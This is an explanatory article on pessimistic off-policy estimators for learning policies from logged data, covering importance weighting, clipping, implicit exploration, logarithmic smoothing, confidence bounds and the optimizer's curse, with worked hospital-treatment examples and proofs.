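# Deliberately pessimistic estimators: when errors on the safe side support a safety claim

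## What it means for an estimator to err on the safe side

A pessimistic estimator is a statistical procedure designed to err in one direction, by underestimating the benefit of a decision rule or overestimating its harm. People use one when they have to judge a new rule from old records because trying the rule out would be slow, expensive or dangerous. For example, a hospital may want to know how well a new rule for choosing treatments would work, but have only the records of patients treated under the old rule. If an estimate that errs low still favors the new rule, the hospital seems to have a good reason to switch. The strength of that reason depends on what "errs low" means, and researchers use "pessimistic" in at least three senses.

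### Policies, values and fixed data

The hospital supplies most of the vocabulary. A patient arrives with some medical history (the situation, or context), a doctor chooses a treatment (the action), and a number between 0 and 1 scores the outcome (the reward, say 1 for recovery and 0 for no recovery). A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. "Always give treatment A" is a policy too, with all its probability on one action. The value of a policy is the average reward it would earn if the hospital used it. Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini (2023), in *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right*, write the value of a policy $\pi$ as

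$$v(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid X)\,r(X,a)\Big],$$

where $X$ is a randomly arriving patient and $r(X,a)$ is the mean reward of treatment $a$ for that patient.

The behaviour policy, $\mu$, chose the actions recorded in the data. The target policy, $\pi$, is the new policy whose value we want to know. To estimate that value, we have a fixed dataset of $n$ records, each holding a situation, the action taken and the reward that followed. We can't add to it, and in a medical dataset, for example, we don't know what a different treatment would have done for the same patient. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, distinguish between using such data to evaluate one given policy and using it to search for a good policy among many.

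The usual way to estimate $\pi$'s value from $\mu$'s records is to reweight them. If the new rule would give treatment A to some kind of patient twice as often as the old rule did, every record of such a patient on treatment A counts double. The factor $\pi(a\mid x)/\mu(a\mid x)$ is the importance weight, and the estimate is the average of weight times reward over all $n$ records. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it averages out to $v(\pi)$ over many datasets of the same kind, provided $\mu$ gave some probability to every action that $\pi$ might take. It can still be far off on any single dataset.

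That proviso is about coverage, which is how well the data represent the actions and situations that a policy would produce. If doctors gave a treatment to one patient in a hundred, a thousand files hold about ten cases of it. Each of those cases carries a weight of 100 when estimating the results of a policy that always gives the treatment, so one lucky recovery moves the estimate by 0.1. If doctors never gave the treatment, there are no cases to reweight. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) point out in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* that it is then easy to construct examples where learning goes wrong however much data there is.

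Coverage requirements vary in strength. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, explains that all-policy coverage requires data on everything that any policy might do, which in the game of Go means nearly every position. Single-policy coverage requires data only on what one policy would do, usually a good one. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, advises practitioners whose coverage is poor to hold off deployment and collect more data.

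Many decisions come in sequences. A state is the situation at one step, and the action taken there affects both the immediate reward and the next state. Reinforcement learning is the study of how to learn policies for such problems. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed dataset, with no new trials. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. Averaging it over the starting states and $\pi$'s first actions gives $\pi$'s value. One reason to estimate Q-functions is that importance weights multiply from step to step. If $\pi$ is twice as likely as $\mu$ to take each of ten actions in a row, the weight is 1,024. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, call this the curse of horizon.

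### Why picking the best-looking option spoils good estimates

Unbiased estimates are not enough when someone compares several and picks the highest, because the highest tends to be an overestimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this problem its name. Its simplest case has three options, each with a true value of zero and an unbiased, normally distributed estimate with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chooser expects 0.85 on average and gets zero, although each estimate is unbiased. The average disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations with two options and 1.54 with ten, according to the pages of the paper reproduced in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019).

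The general proof is short. Write $\tilde v_i$ for the estimate of option $i$ and $v_i$ for its true value. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $i'$ the option that really is best. Then

$$\tilde v_{i^*}-v_{i^*}\;\ge\;\tilde v_{i^*}-v_{i'}\;\ge\;\tilde v_{i'}-v_{i'}.$$

The left step holds because no option has a higher true value than $i'$, and the right step holds because no option has a higher estimate than $i^*$. Because the estimates are unbiased, the last term averages zero, so the first term averages zero or more. The argument doesn't require the errors to be normally distributed or independent.

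The disappointment is smaller when the estimates share their errors, because a shared error raises all the estimates together. It is also smaller when the true values are further apart, because the best option then usually has the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaced their published figures for this second effect but did not change its direction.

The problem is worse with a fixed dataset, because the options rarely have equal amounts of data behind them. The option with the fewest records tends to have the noisiest estimate, so it has a good chance of scoring high by luck. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this spurious correlation: the data happen to contain an irrelevant course of action that earned high rewards by luck, and the learner follows it. Someone who can run new trials soon discovers the error by trying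 the overrated option, but someone limited to a fixed dataset can't try it before deployment.

Take two treatments. A succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials and B in 3 of 4. A greedy chooser compares 60% with 75% and takes B. A pessimistic chooser compares lower confidence bounds, numbers that lie below the true success rates with a stated probability. The standard tool for computing them is Hoeffding's inequality. For $n$ independent results between 0 and 1, it puts the observed average within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of the true mean with probability at least $1-\delta$. Anyone who worries only about overestimates can drop the 2 and use

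$$L=\hat p-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed rate. With $\delta=0.05$ the numbers come out as follows.

| Treatment | Trials | Observed rate | Margin | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.039 | 0.56 |
| B | 4 | 0.75 | 0.612 | 0.14 |

The pessimist chooses A. That seems sensible, since a treatment that works half the time has a 31% chance of three or more successes in four trials. But B would have lost whatever its results, because even four successes out of four would have given a bound of only 0.39. At its observed 75% success rate, B would have needed about 44 trials to overtake A. If B really works 75% of the time, the pessimist gives up 15 recoveries per hundred patients and, with no new trials, never finds out.

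This is partly because Hoeffding's inequality is loose, since it uses only the number and range of the results. An exact binomial calculation gives lower bounds of about 0.57 and 0.25, so the pessimist would still choose A.

Smith and Winkler recommended another remedy, a Bayesian one that mixes each estimate with a prior guess and moves the least reliable estimates furthest towards it. Ben-Haim asks where the prior should come from, and for the two treatments the choice of prior decides which one wins. A prior that treats all success rates as equally likely gives expected rates of 0.60 for A and 0.67 for B, so B wins. A prior worth ten earlier trials with five successes gives 0.60 and 0.57, so A wins. The confidence bound needs no prior, but it treats ignorance about B as a reason to rank B lower.

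### Three claims under one name

In the weakest sense of the term, an estimator is pessimistic if its average over all the datasets that might have been collected is at most the true value, $\mathbb{E}[\hat v(\pi)]\le v(\pi)$. Clipping, which replaces every importance weight above a chosen limit with that limit, has this property when rewards are never negative. Readers can easily read too much into this property. Suppose a new rule would always give treatment C, which doctors gave to one patient in ten and which works half the time. The rule's value is 0.5, and every C record has an importance weight of 10. If we clip the weights at 5, the estimate averages 0.25, half the true value.

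Suppose the hospital has only ten records. Each recovery on C adds 0.5 to the estimate. About 60% of such datasets contain no recovery on C and give an estimate of zero. Another 32% contain one and give 0.5, the true value. The remaining 9% contain two or more and give at least 1.0, double the true value. So an estimator that is too low by half on average can still be too high by a factor of two on the dataset someone actually has, and they can't detect the error from that dataset.

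Gabbianelli and colleagues study a method related to clipping that adds a small constant $\gamma$ to $\mu$'s probability in each weight. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate exceeds the truth by no more than $\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/(2\gamma n)$ for all $|\Pi|$ candidate policies at once. This bound shrinks as the number of records $n$ grows. With 1,000 records, 1,000 candidates, $\gamma=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, it is about 0.05. Subtracting the bound from every estimate gives values that, with at least 95% probability, are all at or below the truth, which is a stronger guarantee than being low on average.

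A lower confidence bound gives a stronger guarantee. It is a number $L$ with $\Pr(L\le v(\pi))\ge 1-\delta$, which limits how often the procedure fails. At $\delta=0.05$, at most one dataset in twenty gives a bound above the truth. Neither this guarantee nor being low on average implies the other. Treatment C shows that an estimator can be low on average without meeting the guarantee. Conversely, a procedure that is 0.1 too low on 95 datasets out of 100 and 10 too high on the other five meets the 95% standard, but is about 0.4 too high on average.

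The optimizer's curse also affects the bounds. If we compute a separate 95% bound for each of 100 policies, as many as five may be false on average, and picking the policy with the highest bound favours the false ones. Using $\delta/100$ in place of $\delta$ for each bound makes all 100 hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. With 1,000 trials per policy, this increases the Hoeffding margin from 0.039 to 0.062. The increase is modest, but someone has to remember to make the correction and count every policy they looked at.

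A worst case over a set of hypotheses is another kind of claim. The analyst lists the ways the world might be, works out the policy's value in each, and takes the lowest. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, state the pessimism principle as choosing the policy that does best in the worst possible world. Jiang and Xie describe a version for Q-functions, which starts from a list of candidates, discards those that fit the data badly, and reports the lowest value that any remaining candidate assigns to the policy. If the true Q-function is among the remaining candidates, the reported value cannot be higher than the policy's true value.

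The worst case over the candidate Q-functions the analyst keeps is guaranteed not to overestimate the true value only if the true Q-function is among them. Sampling noise might lead the analyst to discard it, but a suitable threshold keeps the chance of that under $\delta$, which makes the worst case a kind of confidence bound. However, $\delta$ doesn't cover the possibility that the true Q-function was never on the original list. Ben-Haim works with sets that have no probability attached, in which each true value lies within $h$ error units of its estimate and the worst case is the estimate minus $h$ units. This looks like a lower confidence bound, but it doesn't specify how often the truth falls outside the set, and estimating that frequency requires further assumptions.

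### Where the methods came from

The oldest ingredient of these estimators is reweighting. In 1952, the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson weighted each unit sampled from a finite population by the inverse of its chance of selection. Machine-learning researchers call this inverse propensity scoring. Ionides (2008), in *Truncated Importance Sampling*, proposed capping the largest weights to lower the mean squared error in simulations, including a model of cholera epidemics. The cap made estimates steadier but biased them downward, a side effect that was unrelated to safety.

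Swaminathan and Joachims used pessimism to choose between policies. Estimates are steady for policies that resemble the behaviour policy but vary widely for policies that stray from it, so a fair comparison has to account for the difference. Their method, counterfactual risk minimisation, adds a penalty for variability to each policy's estimated loss and picks the policy with the best conservative bound. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) credits them with the pessimism principle for logged bandit data. In 2020, several groups published pessimistic methods for offline reinforcement learning, which deals with problems of many steps. These methods included conservative Q-learning. Jin and colleagues supplied a general theory the same year, in which the penalty is the exploration bonus from ordinary reinforcement learning with its sign flipped.

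### Rewards low, costs high

A safe-side estimate is too low for a reward and too high for a harm, such as the rate of a serious side effect. A confidence bound on the safe side therefore subtracts the margin from an estimated reward and adds it to an estimated harm. If none of four patients has the side effect, the 95% Hoeffding upper bound on its rate is 0.61, and if none of a thousand does, the bound is 0.039. Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024) define pessimism through upper bounds in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* because they measure performance as a risk to minimise.

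The rule is easier to break with clipped weights, because clipping pulls an estimate towards zero whatever it measures. Suppose treatment C causes a side effect in half its patients, and the hospital applies the same limit of 5 to the same weights of 10. The estimated rate of harm averages 0.25 when the true rate is 0.5. So the same code that errs on the safe side when it estimates recoveries makes the treatment look safer than it is when it estimates side effects. If the score mixes benefit and harm, such as +1 for recovery and −1 for death, clipping may push the estimate either way.

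Swaminathan and Joachims describe a problem with minimising such an estimate. A policy that avoids every action in the data has an estimated loss of zero, the best possible score, so the learner picks the policy about which it has no information. The objective is a lower bound on the loss, but the learner needs an upper bound. Swaminathan and Joachims fix this by subtracting the largest possible loss from every loss before reweighting, so that all the values are zero or negative. In the hospital example, this is equivalent to estimating the share of patients who escape the side effect and subtracting it from 1. The estimated share averages 0.25 after clipping, so the estimated rate of harm averages 0.75, which is on the safe side of 0.5. A policy that the data do not cover at all now gets an estimated harm of 1.

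## Proofs for importance weights that are clipped or smoothed

Inverse propensity scoring, the reweighting method of Horvitz and Thompson, is right on average for a reason that takes one line of algebra. Write $w=\pi(A\mid X)/\mu(A\mid X)$ for the importance weight of a record with situation $X$, action $A$ and reward $R$. For a patient with history $x$, the average of $wR$ over the treatments the doctors might have chosen is

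$$\sum_a \mu(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x)}\,r(x,a)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,r(x,a).$$

The behaviour policy's probabilities cancel, leaving the target policy's average reward for that patient. Averaging over patients gives $v(\pi)$, so the estimate $\hat v(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_t w_tR_t$ has mean $v(\pi)$ for any number of records.

Without coverage, the cancellation fails because any action with $\mu(a\mid x)=0$ drops out of the sum on the left. If rewards are non-negative, the estimate is then too low on average by exactly the expected reward from such actions under $\pi$.

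Squaring the weight leaves one $\mu$ in the denominator, and this is where the trouble with rare actions starts. A record's contribution has second moment

$$\mathbb{E}[(wR)^2]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a \frac{\pi(a\mid X)^2}{\mu(a\mid X)}\,\mathbb{E}[R^2\mid X,a]\Big].$$

A policy that always gives a treatment that works half the time has a value of 0.5. If doctors gave that treatment to one patient in a hundred, the estimate of this value has a standard deviation of 0.22 with 1,000 records and still 0.07 with 10,000.

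The standard deviation understates the problem when the weights have no upper limit. *New Bounds and Truncation Boundaries for Importance Sampling* (Liang, Jiang and Fu, 2025) shows that the error of the plain estimate can grow like $1/\sqrt{n\delta}$ as the permitted failure probability $\delta$ shrinks, and constructs cases where no better rate is possible. In those cases, going from 95% to 99.5% confidence at the same accuracy takes ten times as many records. If the analyst truncates the weights at a limit matched to the sample size, the error depends on $\ln(1/\delta)$ instead, and the same step takes about 1.8 times as many.

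### Shrinking the weights

Clipping at a limit $M$ replaces $w$ by $\min(w,M)$. (Language-model trainers also clip probability ratios, but they do it to limit the size of a training step.) Implicit exploration, the method with the constant $\gamma$ in the denominator, gets its name because it acts as if the behaviour policy had explored a little more than it did. Logarithmic smoothing compresses the product of weight and reward. Sakhi and colleagues define it for costs between −1 and 0, and substituting $R=-c$ gives the version for rewards. The three estimates are

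$$\frac1n\sum_t\min(w_t,M)R_t,\qquad \frac1n\sum_t\frac{\pi(A_t\mid X_t)}{\mu(A_t\mid X_t)+\gamma}R_t,\qquad \frac1n\sum_t\frac1\lambda\ln(1+\lambda w_tR_t).$$

The table shows how much a single record with reward 1 contributes when the target policy always takes the logged action, for $M=20$ and $\gamma=\lambda=0.05$.

| Importance weight | Clipping | Implicit exploration | Logarithmic smoothing |
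|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.7 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 20 | 16.7 | 35.8 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 19.6 | 78.6 |

Every modified weight is at most the original weight $w$, because clipping can only reduce a weight, a larger denominator can only reduce a fraction, and $\ln(1+y)\le y$. If $R\ge0$, each record therefore contributes at most $wR$, so the estimate is at most $v(\pi)$ on average.

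Sakhi and colleagues turn this into a general condition, which they call (C1). For rewards it requires a record's contribution $g$ to satisfy

$$0\le g\le \frac{\pi(A\mid X)}{\mu(A\mid X)}\,R.$$

Exponential smoothing, which raises $\mu$ to a power between 0 and 1, satisfies the condition. So does "freezing", a method from *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* that sets the contribution to zero when it would be too large.

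Some popular corrections to importance weights fail (C1). *Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning* (Aouali, Brunel and colleagues, 2024) compares four corrections, including the harmonic correction, which replaces $w$ by $w/((1-\lambda)w+\lambda)$ and so raises any weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the behaviour policy takes an action half the time, the target policy takes it a tenth of the time, and only that action earns a reward, which is always 1. With $\lambda=0.5$, the weight rises from 0.2 to 0.33, and the estimate averages 0.17 when the true value is 0.1. An analyst who wants an estimate that errs on the safe side therefore has to check (C1) and can't assume that a correction satisfies it just because it reduces variance.

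The size of the shortfall differs between the methods. For clipping it is $\mathbb{E}[(w-M)_+R]$, where $(\cdot)_+$ turns negative numbers into zero. Gabbianelli and colleagues wrote that they knew of no work that had derived this bias, although clipping is widely used in the field. Girard, Bibaut and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits*, bound the bias using the variance of the importance weights. One such bound follows from the inequality $(w-M)_+\le (w-1)^2/(4(M-1))$, valid for $M>1$. Since the weights average 1 under full coverage, the shortfall is at most $\mathrm{Var}(w)/(4(M-1))$. Girard and colleagues raise the limit as records accumulate, so that the bias shrinks.

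For implicit exploration the calculation is exact. Since $\mu/(\mu+\gamma)=1-\gamma/(\mu+\gamma)$, the estimate $\tilde v$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde v(\pi)]=v(\pi)-\gamma C_\gamma(\pi),\qquad C_\gamma(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a\frac{\pi(a\mid X)}{\mu(a\mid X)+\gamma}\,r(X,a)\Big].$$

The coverage ratio $C_\gamma$ is large when $\pi$'s reward comes from actions that $\mu$ rarely took, but it never exceeds $1/\gamma$. For the treatment that one patient in a hundred received, $\gamma=0.01$ gives $C_\gamma=25$ and a bias of −0.25, which in magnitude is half the policy's value.

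The logarithmic smoothing estimate falls short of $v(\pi)$ on average by at most $\lambda S_\lambda(\pi)$, where $S_\lambda(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[(wR)^2/(1+\lambda wR)]$, because $\ln(1+y)\ge y/(1+y)$. Its variance is at most $v(\pi)/(\lambda n)$, even though a single record's contribution has no upper limit.

### How far the estimate can overshoot

Gabbianelli and colleagues limit the overshoot of implicit exploration with a lemma that one of them, Gergely Neu, had proved in 2015 for online learning. Let $\hat r=wR$ be a record's original contribution and $\tilde r$ its contribution after adding $\gamma$. Because $\pi R\le1$,

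$$\tilde r=\frac{\pi R}{\mu+\gamma}\le\frac{\pi R}{\mu+\gamma\pi R}=\frac{\hat r}{1+\gamma\hat r}\le\frac{\ln(1+2\gamma\hat r)}{2\gamma}.$$

The last step uses $\ln(1+y)\ge y/(1+y/2)$ with $y=2\gamma\hat r$. Rearranging gives $e^{2\gamma\tilde r}\le1+2\gamma\hat r$. The right-hand side is linear in $\hat r$, so its average depends on the mean of $\hat r$ alone, which is $v(\pi)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{2\gamma\tilde r}\big]\le1+2\gamma v(\pi)\le e^{2\gamma v(\pi)}.$$

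The variance, the quantity that rare actions inflate, never enters. For $n$ independent records it follows that $\exp\big(2\gamma\sum_t(\tilde r_t-v(\pi))\big)$ has mean at most 1. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean at most 1 exceeds $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. Taking logarithms, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\tilde v(\pi)-v(\pi)\le\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\gamma n}.$$

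For the bound to hold for $|\Pi|$ policies at once, $|\Pi|/\delta$ replaces $1/\delta$. With $\gamma=0.01$, 10,000 records and one policy, the overshoot is at most about 0.015 at 95% confidence, whether the policy resembles the behaviour policy or takes actions that nobody took.

The proof assumes that the analyst fixes $\gamma$ before looking at the data and knows the true $\mu$. An advertising system can log the probability with which it chose each advert, but doctors don't record such probabilities, so the analyst has to estimate them. Suppose doctors gave a treatment to 20% of patients and the analyst believes it was 10%. If the treatment works half the time, a policy of always giving it has value 0.5, but implicit exploration with $\gamma=0.01$ gives an estimate that averages 0.91, an error that no choice of $\delta$ accounts for.

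The second lemma limits how far the estimate can fall below the truth. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$v(\pi)-\tilde v(\pi)\le\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\gamma n}+2\gamma C_\gamma(\pi).$$

Its proof starts from $e^{-y}\le1-y+y^2/2$ for $y\ge0$, which gives, for any non-negative random quantity $Y$ and any $s>0$,

$$\mathbb{E}[e^{-sY}]\le\exp\big(-s\,\mathbb{E}[Y]+s^2\,\mathbb{E}[Y^2]/2\big).$$

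With $Y=\tilde r$ and $s=2\gamma$, the result follows from $\mathbb{E}[\tilde r^2]\le C_\gamma(\pi)$ and Markov's inequality. One $\gamma C_\gamma$ term in the result is the bias, and the other allows for random fluctuation.

### Why the two tails differ

All the contributions are non-negative, so a single record can raise the estimate a lot but can never push it below zero. The estimate is far too low only when many records contribute too little at once. The lower tail is therefore light even for the plain estimate with $\gamma=0$, and only the upper tail needs to be controlled.

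Textbook results such as Bernstein's inequality bound both tails in the same way, and their margins include a term proportional to the largest possible weight. If a small group of patients had one chance in a million of receiving a treatment that the target policy would give them, the largest weight is at least a million. With 10,000 records, the two-sided Bernstein margin then exceeds 100, though the quantity being estimated lies between 0 and 1. If the chance was zero in even one situation, most earlier guarantees for learning from such data are uninformative.

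A symmetric margin is also wasteful after shrinking. In the earlier example of a treatment that one patient in a hundred received, with $\gamma=0.01$ and 10,000 records, the estimate averages 0.25 and the true value is 0.5. Subtracting the overshoot margin of 0.015 gives a lower bound of about 0.235. A symmetric margin must also cover the undershoot, which is at most 0.515 by the second lemma, and subtracting that gives a negative number. A lower bound doesn't need the larger margin, because an estimate that is too low is already on the safe side. Gabbianelli and colleagues advise against two-sided inequalities for importance-weighted estimates whenever rewards are positive.

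Aouali and colleagues defend two-sided bounds with an example that, in terms of rewards, amounts to estimating every policy's value as zero. This estimate never exceeds the true value, so it satisfies any one-sided guarantee, but it is useless for comparing policies. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Gabbianelli and colleagues also bound both sides, using a different tool for each. Showing that a policy's value is at least a given amount requires only the bound on overestimation, while the bound on underestimation matters for getting the learner to find a good policy.

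### From the two lemmas to a regret bound

Regret is the value lost by using the learner's policy $\hat\pi$ in place of some comparator $\pi^*$, usually the best policy in the class. The learner picks the policy with the highest $\tilde v$. Apply each lemma with failure probability $\delta/2$ and write $\ell=\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$v(\hat\pi)\ge\tilde v(\hat\pi)-\frac{\ell}{2\gamma n}\ge\tilde v(\pi^*)-\frac{\ell}{2\gamma n}\ge v(\pi^*)-\frac{\ell}{\gamma n}-2\gamma C_\gamma(\pi^*).$$

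The first step uses the overshoot lemma, the middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest estimate, and the last step uses the undershoot lemma. With $\gamma=\sqrt{\ell/n}$, the regret is at most $(2C_\gamma(\pi^*)+1)\sqrt{\ell/n}$.

The regret bound depends on coverage only through how well the data cover the comparator, which here is the best candidate policy. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate policies and 10,000 records, $\delta=0.05$, and the best policy always gives a treatment that works half the time. If doctors gave that treatment to half the patients, the regret is at most 0.09. If they gave it to one in a hundred, the bound is 0.80, which is vacuous because the best policy is worth only 0.5. The learner might still do well in the second case, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

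The overshoot margin is the same for every policy, so the learner can leave it out without changing the ranking. Older methods subtract a separate penalty from each policy's estimate, larger for policies further from the behaviour policy. Gabbianelli and colleagues warn that an oversized penalty can favour policies that have never earned any reward in the data. For example, suppose doctors gave treatment D to 1% of patients and it worked for 60% of them, and gave treatment E to half their patients and it never worked. Let the penalty be 0.01 times the average of $\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)/\mu(a\mid x)$, a form used in one of those older methods. "Always D" then scores $0.6-1=-0.4$ and "always E" scores $0-0.02=-0.02$, so the learner chooses E despite its thousands of recorded failures.

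Implicit exploration can't make this mistake, since a policy with no observed rewards gets an estimate of exactly zero and any policy with some observed reward gets more. But too large a $\gamma$ can still rank a worse policy above a better one. Suppose doctors gave one treatment to 90% of patients, with 30% success, and another to 10%, with 80% success. The shrunken estimates average $0.27/(0.9+\gamma)$ for always giving the first and $0.08/(0.1+\gamma)$ for always giving the second. Once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.24, the first treatment has the higher average estimate, even though it is worse, because doctors used it more often.

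### Which way of shrinking gives the highest lower bound

Sakhi and colleagues ask which contribution $g$ allowed by (C1) gives the tightest guarantee. They start with a bound that uses the average of $g$ and of its square. In terms of rewards, and in a slightly simplified form, it says that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$v(\pi)\ge\frac1n\sum_t\Big(g_t-\frac\lambda2g_t^2\Big)-\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda n}.$$

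The proof has the same shape as the overshoot lemma, with the inequality $y-y^2/2\le\ln(1+y)$ in place of the earlier one.

The highest bound comes from maximising $g-\lambda g^2/2$ for each record separately, subject to $0\le g\le wR$. The parabola peaks at $g=1/\lambda$, so the best choice is $g=\min(wR,1/\lambda)$. If rewards are 0 or 1, this is ordinary clipping with $M=1/\lambda$. For other rewards, it clips the product $wR$ instead of the weight. With a limit of 20, a record with weight 100 and reward 0.1 contributes 2 if the weight is clipped and 10 if the product is clipped. Clipping the product is the best choice for this bound at a given $\lambda$, but not necessarily the best estimator overall.

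Using more moments of $g$ improves the bound, and in the limit the best choice is $g=wR$ with no clipping. The formula then contains the logarithm of $1+\lambda wR$, which is how Sakhi and colleagues arrived at logarithmic smoothing. The same logarithm appears in Neu's proof, which uses the inequality $\tilde r\le\ln(1+2\gamma\hat r)/(2\gamma)$. With $\lambda=2\gamma$, the log-smoothed estimate is therefore at least as high as the one from implicit exploration and obeys the same overshoot bound, so its lower bound is never worse. Keeping $1+\lambda v(\pi)$ improves the lower bound slightly more, because the earlier proof bounded this term above by an exponential.

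How much this matters depends on the amount of data. Suppose a tenth of patients received a treatment that works half the time, and the target policy always gives that treatment. The true value is then 0.5. If the dataset contains exactly the expected number of recoveries, the 95% lower bounds are as follows.

| Records | $\lambda$ | Clipping at $1/\lambda$ | Implicit exploration, $\gamma=\lambda/2$ | Logarithmic smoothing |
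|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | below 0 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.437 | 0.440 | 0.443 |

With 10,000 records the choice hardly matters. With 100, clipping gives a vacuous bound and the other two give weak ones.

All these methods require the analyst to choose $\lambda$, $\gamma$ or $M$ in advance. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* removes this choice by treating the problem as a bet. For a candidate value $\nu$, a gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes a fraction $b$ of it on each record, which multiplies the money by $1-b+b\,wR/\nu$. If $\nu$ is the true value, the game is fair, so the money has at most a $\delta$ chance of ever reaching $1/\delta$. The analyst therefore rejects every $\nu$ for which the money reaches $1/\delta$, and uses the smallest remaining $\nu$ as the lower bound. If $b$ varies with $\nu$ so that $b/((1-b)\nu)=\lambda$,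 this gives exactly the bound from logarithmic smoothing. The paper's method spreads the money over all values of $b$ instead of picking one. Its guarantee for selecting a policy depends on the standard deviation of $wR$, whereas the guarantees from Gabbianelli et al. and Sakhi et al. depend on versions of the second moment.

### Infinitely many policies

A neural network defines a policy for every setting of its parameters, so $\ln|\Pi|$ is infinite and the bounds above fail. PAC-Bayesian bounds get round this by judging a probability distribution $Q$ over policies. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) Before seeing the data, the analyst fixes a prior distribution $P$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, which measures how far $Q$ has moved from $P$, takes the place of the number of policies. Gabbianelli and colleagues prove that, for all $Q$ at once and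 with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\tilde v(Q)-v(Q)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2\gamma n}.$$

The exponential in the overshoot proof has mean at most 1 for every policy, so its mean is also at most 1 when averaged over policies drawn from a distribution $P$ that doesn't depend on the data. A change-of-measure inequality then extends the bound from $P$ to any distribution $Q$ by adding a $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ term. If $P$ is uniform over $|\Pi|$ policies and $Q$ picks one of them, the divergence is $\ln|\Pi|$ and the result is the earlier bound for finitely many policies. In the earlier example with $\gamma=0.01$ and 10,000 records, a divergence of 10 raises the margin from 0.015 to 0.065.

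The margin now differs between distributions, so the learner has to subtract it. Sakhi and colleagues usually choose a prior that reproduces the behaviour policy, which makes the divergence a charge for departing from what the doctors did. They also replace logarithmic smoothing with a version that is linear in $\pi$,

$$\frac1n\sum_t\frac{\pi(A_t\mid X_t)}{\lambda}\ln\Big(1+\frac{\lambda R_t}{\mu(A_t\mid X_t)}\Big),$$

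because the PAC-Bayesian argument needs linearity. Since the logarithm is concave, this version is never higher than the original.

Companies often retrain a policy, deploy it, collect more data and retrain again. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (Haddouche and Sakhi, 2025) extends the bound to that case. The extended bound holds after every batch simultaneously, with $n$ counting all the records so far, so the analyst doesn't have to divide $\delta$ among the updates. The proof uses Ville's inequality, a version of Markov's inequality that covers a whole sequence of times.

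They also point out that the error term in the 2024 method's learning guarantee doesn't vanish even if the behaviour policy is already optimal, so the guarantee improves only as $1/\sqrt n$. Girard and colleagues avoid a similar difficulty by subtracting 1 from every clipped weight, which turns the target into the improvement over the behaviour policy. A policy identical to the behaviour policy then gets an estimated improvement of exactly zero, with no noise.

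### Harms reverse the direction

Shrinking the weights makes a harm look smaller than it is, as happened with the side effects of treatment C. Now suppose the behaviour policy takes action B 1% of the time and action A otherwise, while the target policy takes each half the time. B does harm in 4% of cases and A never does, so the target policy's true rate of harm is 2%. B's importance weight is 50. If that weight is clipped at 10, the estimated rate of harm averages $0.01\times10\times0.04=0.4\%$, a fifth of the true rate.

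As with treatment C, recoding the reward as "no harm" restores the safe direction. A contributes 0.5 on average and B contributes $0.01\times10\times0.96=0.096$, so the estimated rate of no harm is 59.6% and the estimated rate of harm is 40.4%. This is safely above the true 2% but nearly useless, since it would rule out a policy that harms one person in fifty along with one that harms one in three. The estimates of 0.4% and 40.4% differ because clipping removed 40% of the target policy's probability, which the first calculation treats as entirely harmless and the second as entirely harmful.

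A smaller $\gamma$ shrinks the weights less, which reduces the bias but widens the margin, so it lowers the upper bound only up to a point. Implicit exploration with $\gamma=0.002$, again with "no harm" as the reward, gives an average estimated harm of 10.1%. With 10,000 records, the 95% margin adds 7.5 points, for an upper bound of about 17.6%.

When harm is the recorded number, the undershoot lemma still limits how far the truth can lie above the estimate, but the limit depends on $C_\gamma$, which then contains the unknown rates of harm. If the analyst assumes the worst for those rates, the lemma adds more than 50 points when $\gamma=0.01$. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* describes upper confidence bounds for unbounded non-negative quantities as a nontrivial problem and leaves them aside. A rare, heavily weighted harm may be missing from the records even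 if such harms do happen.

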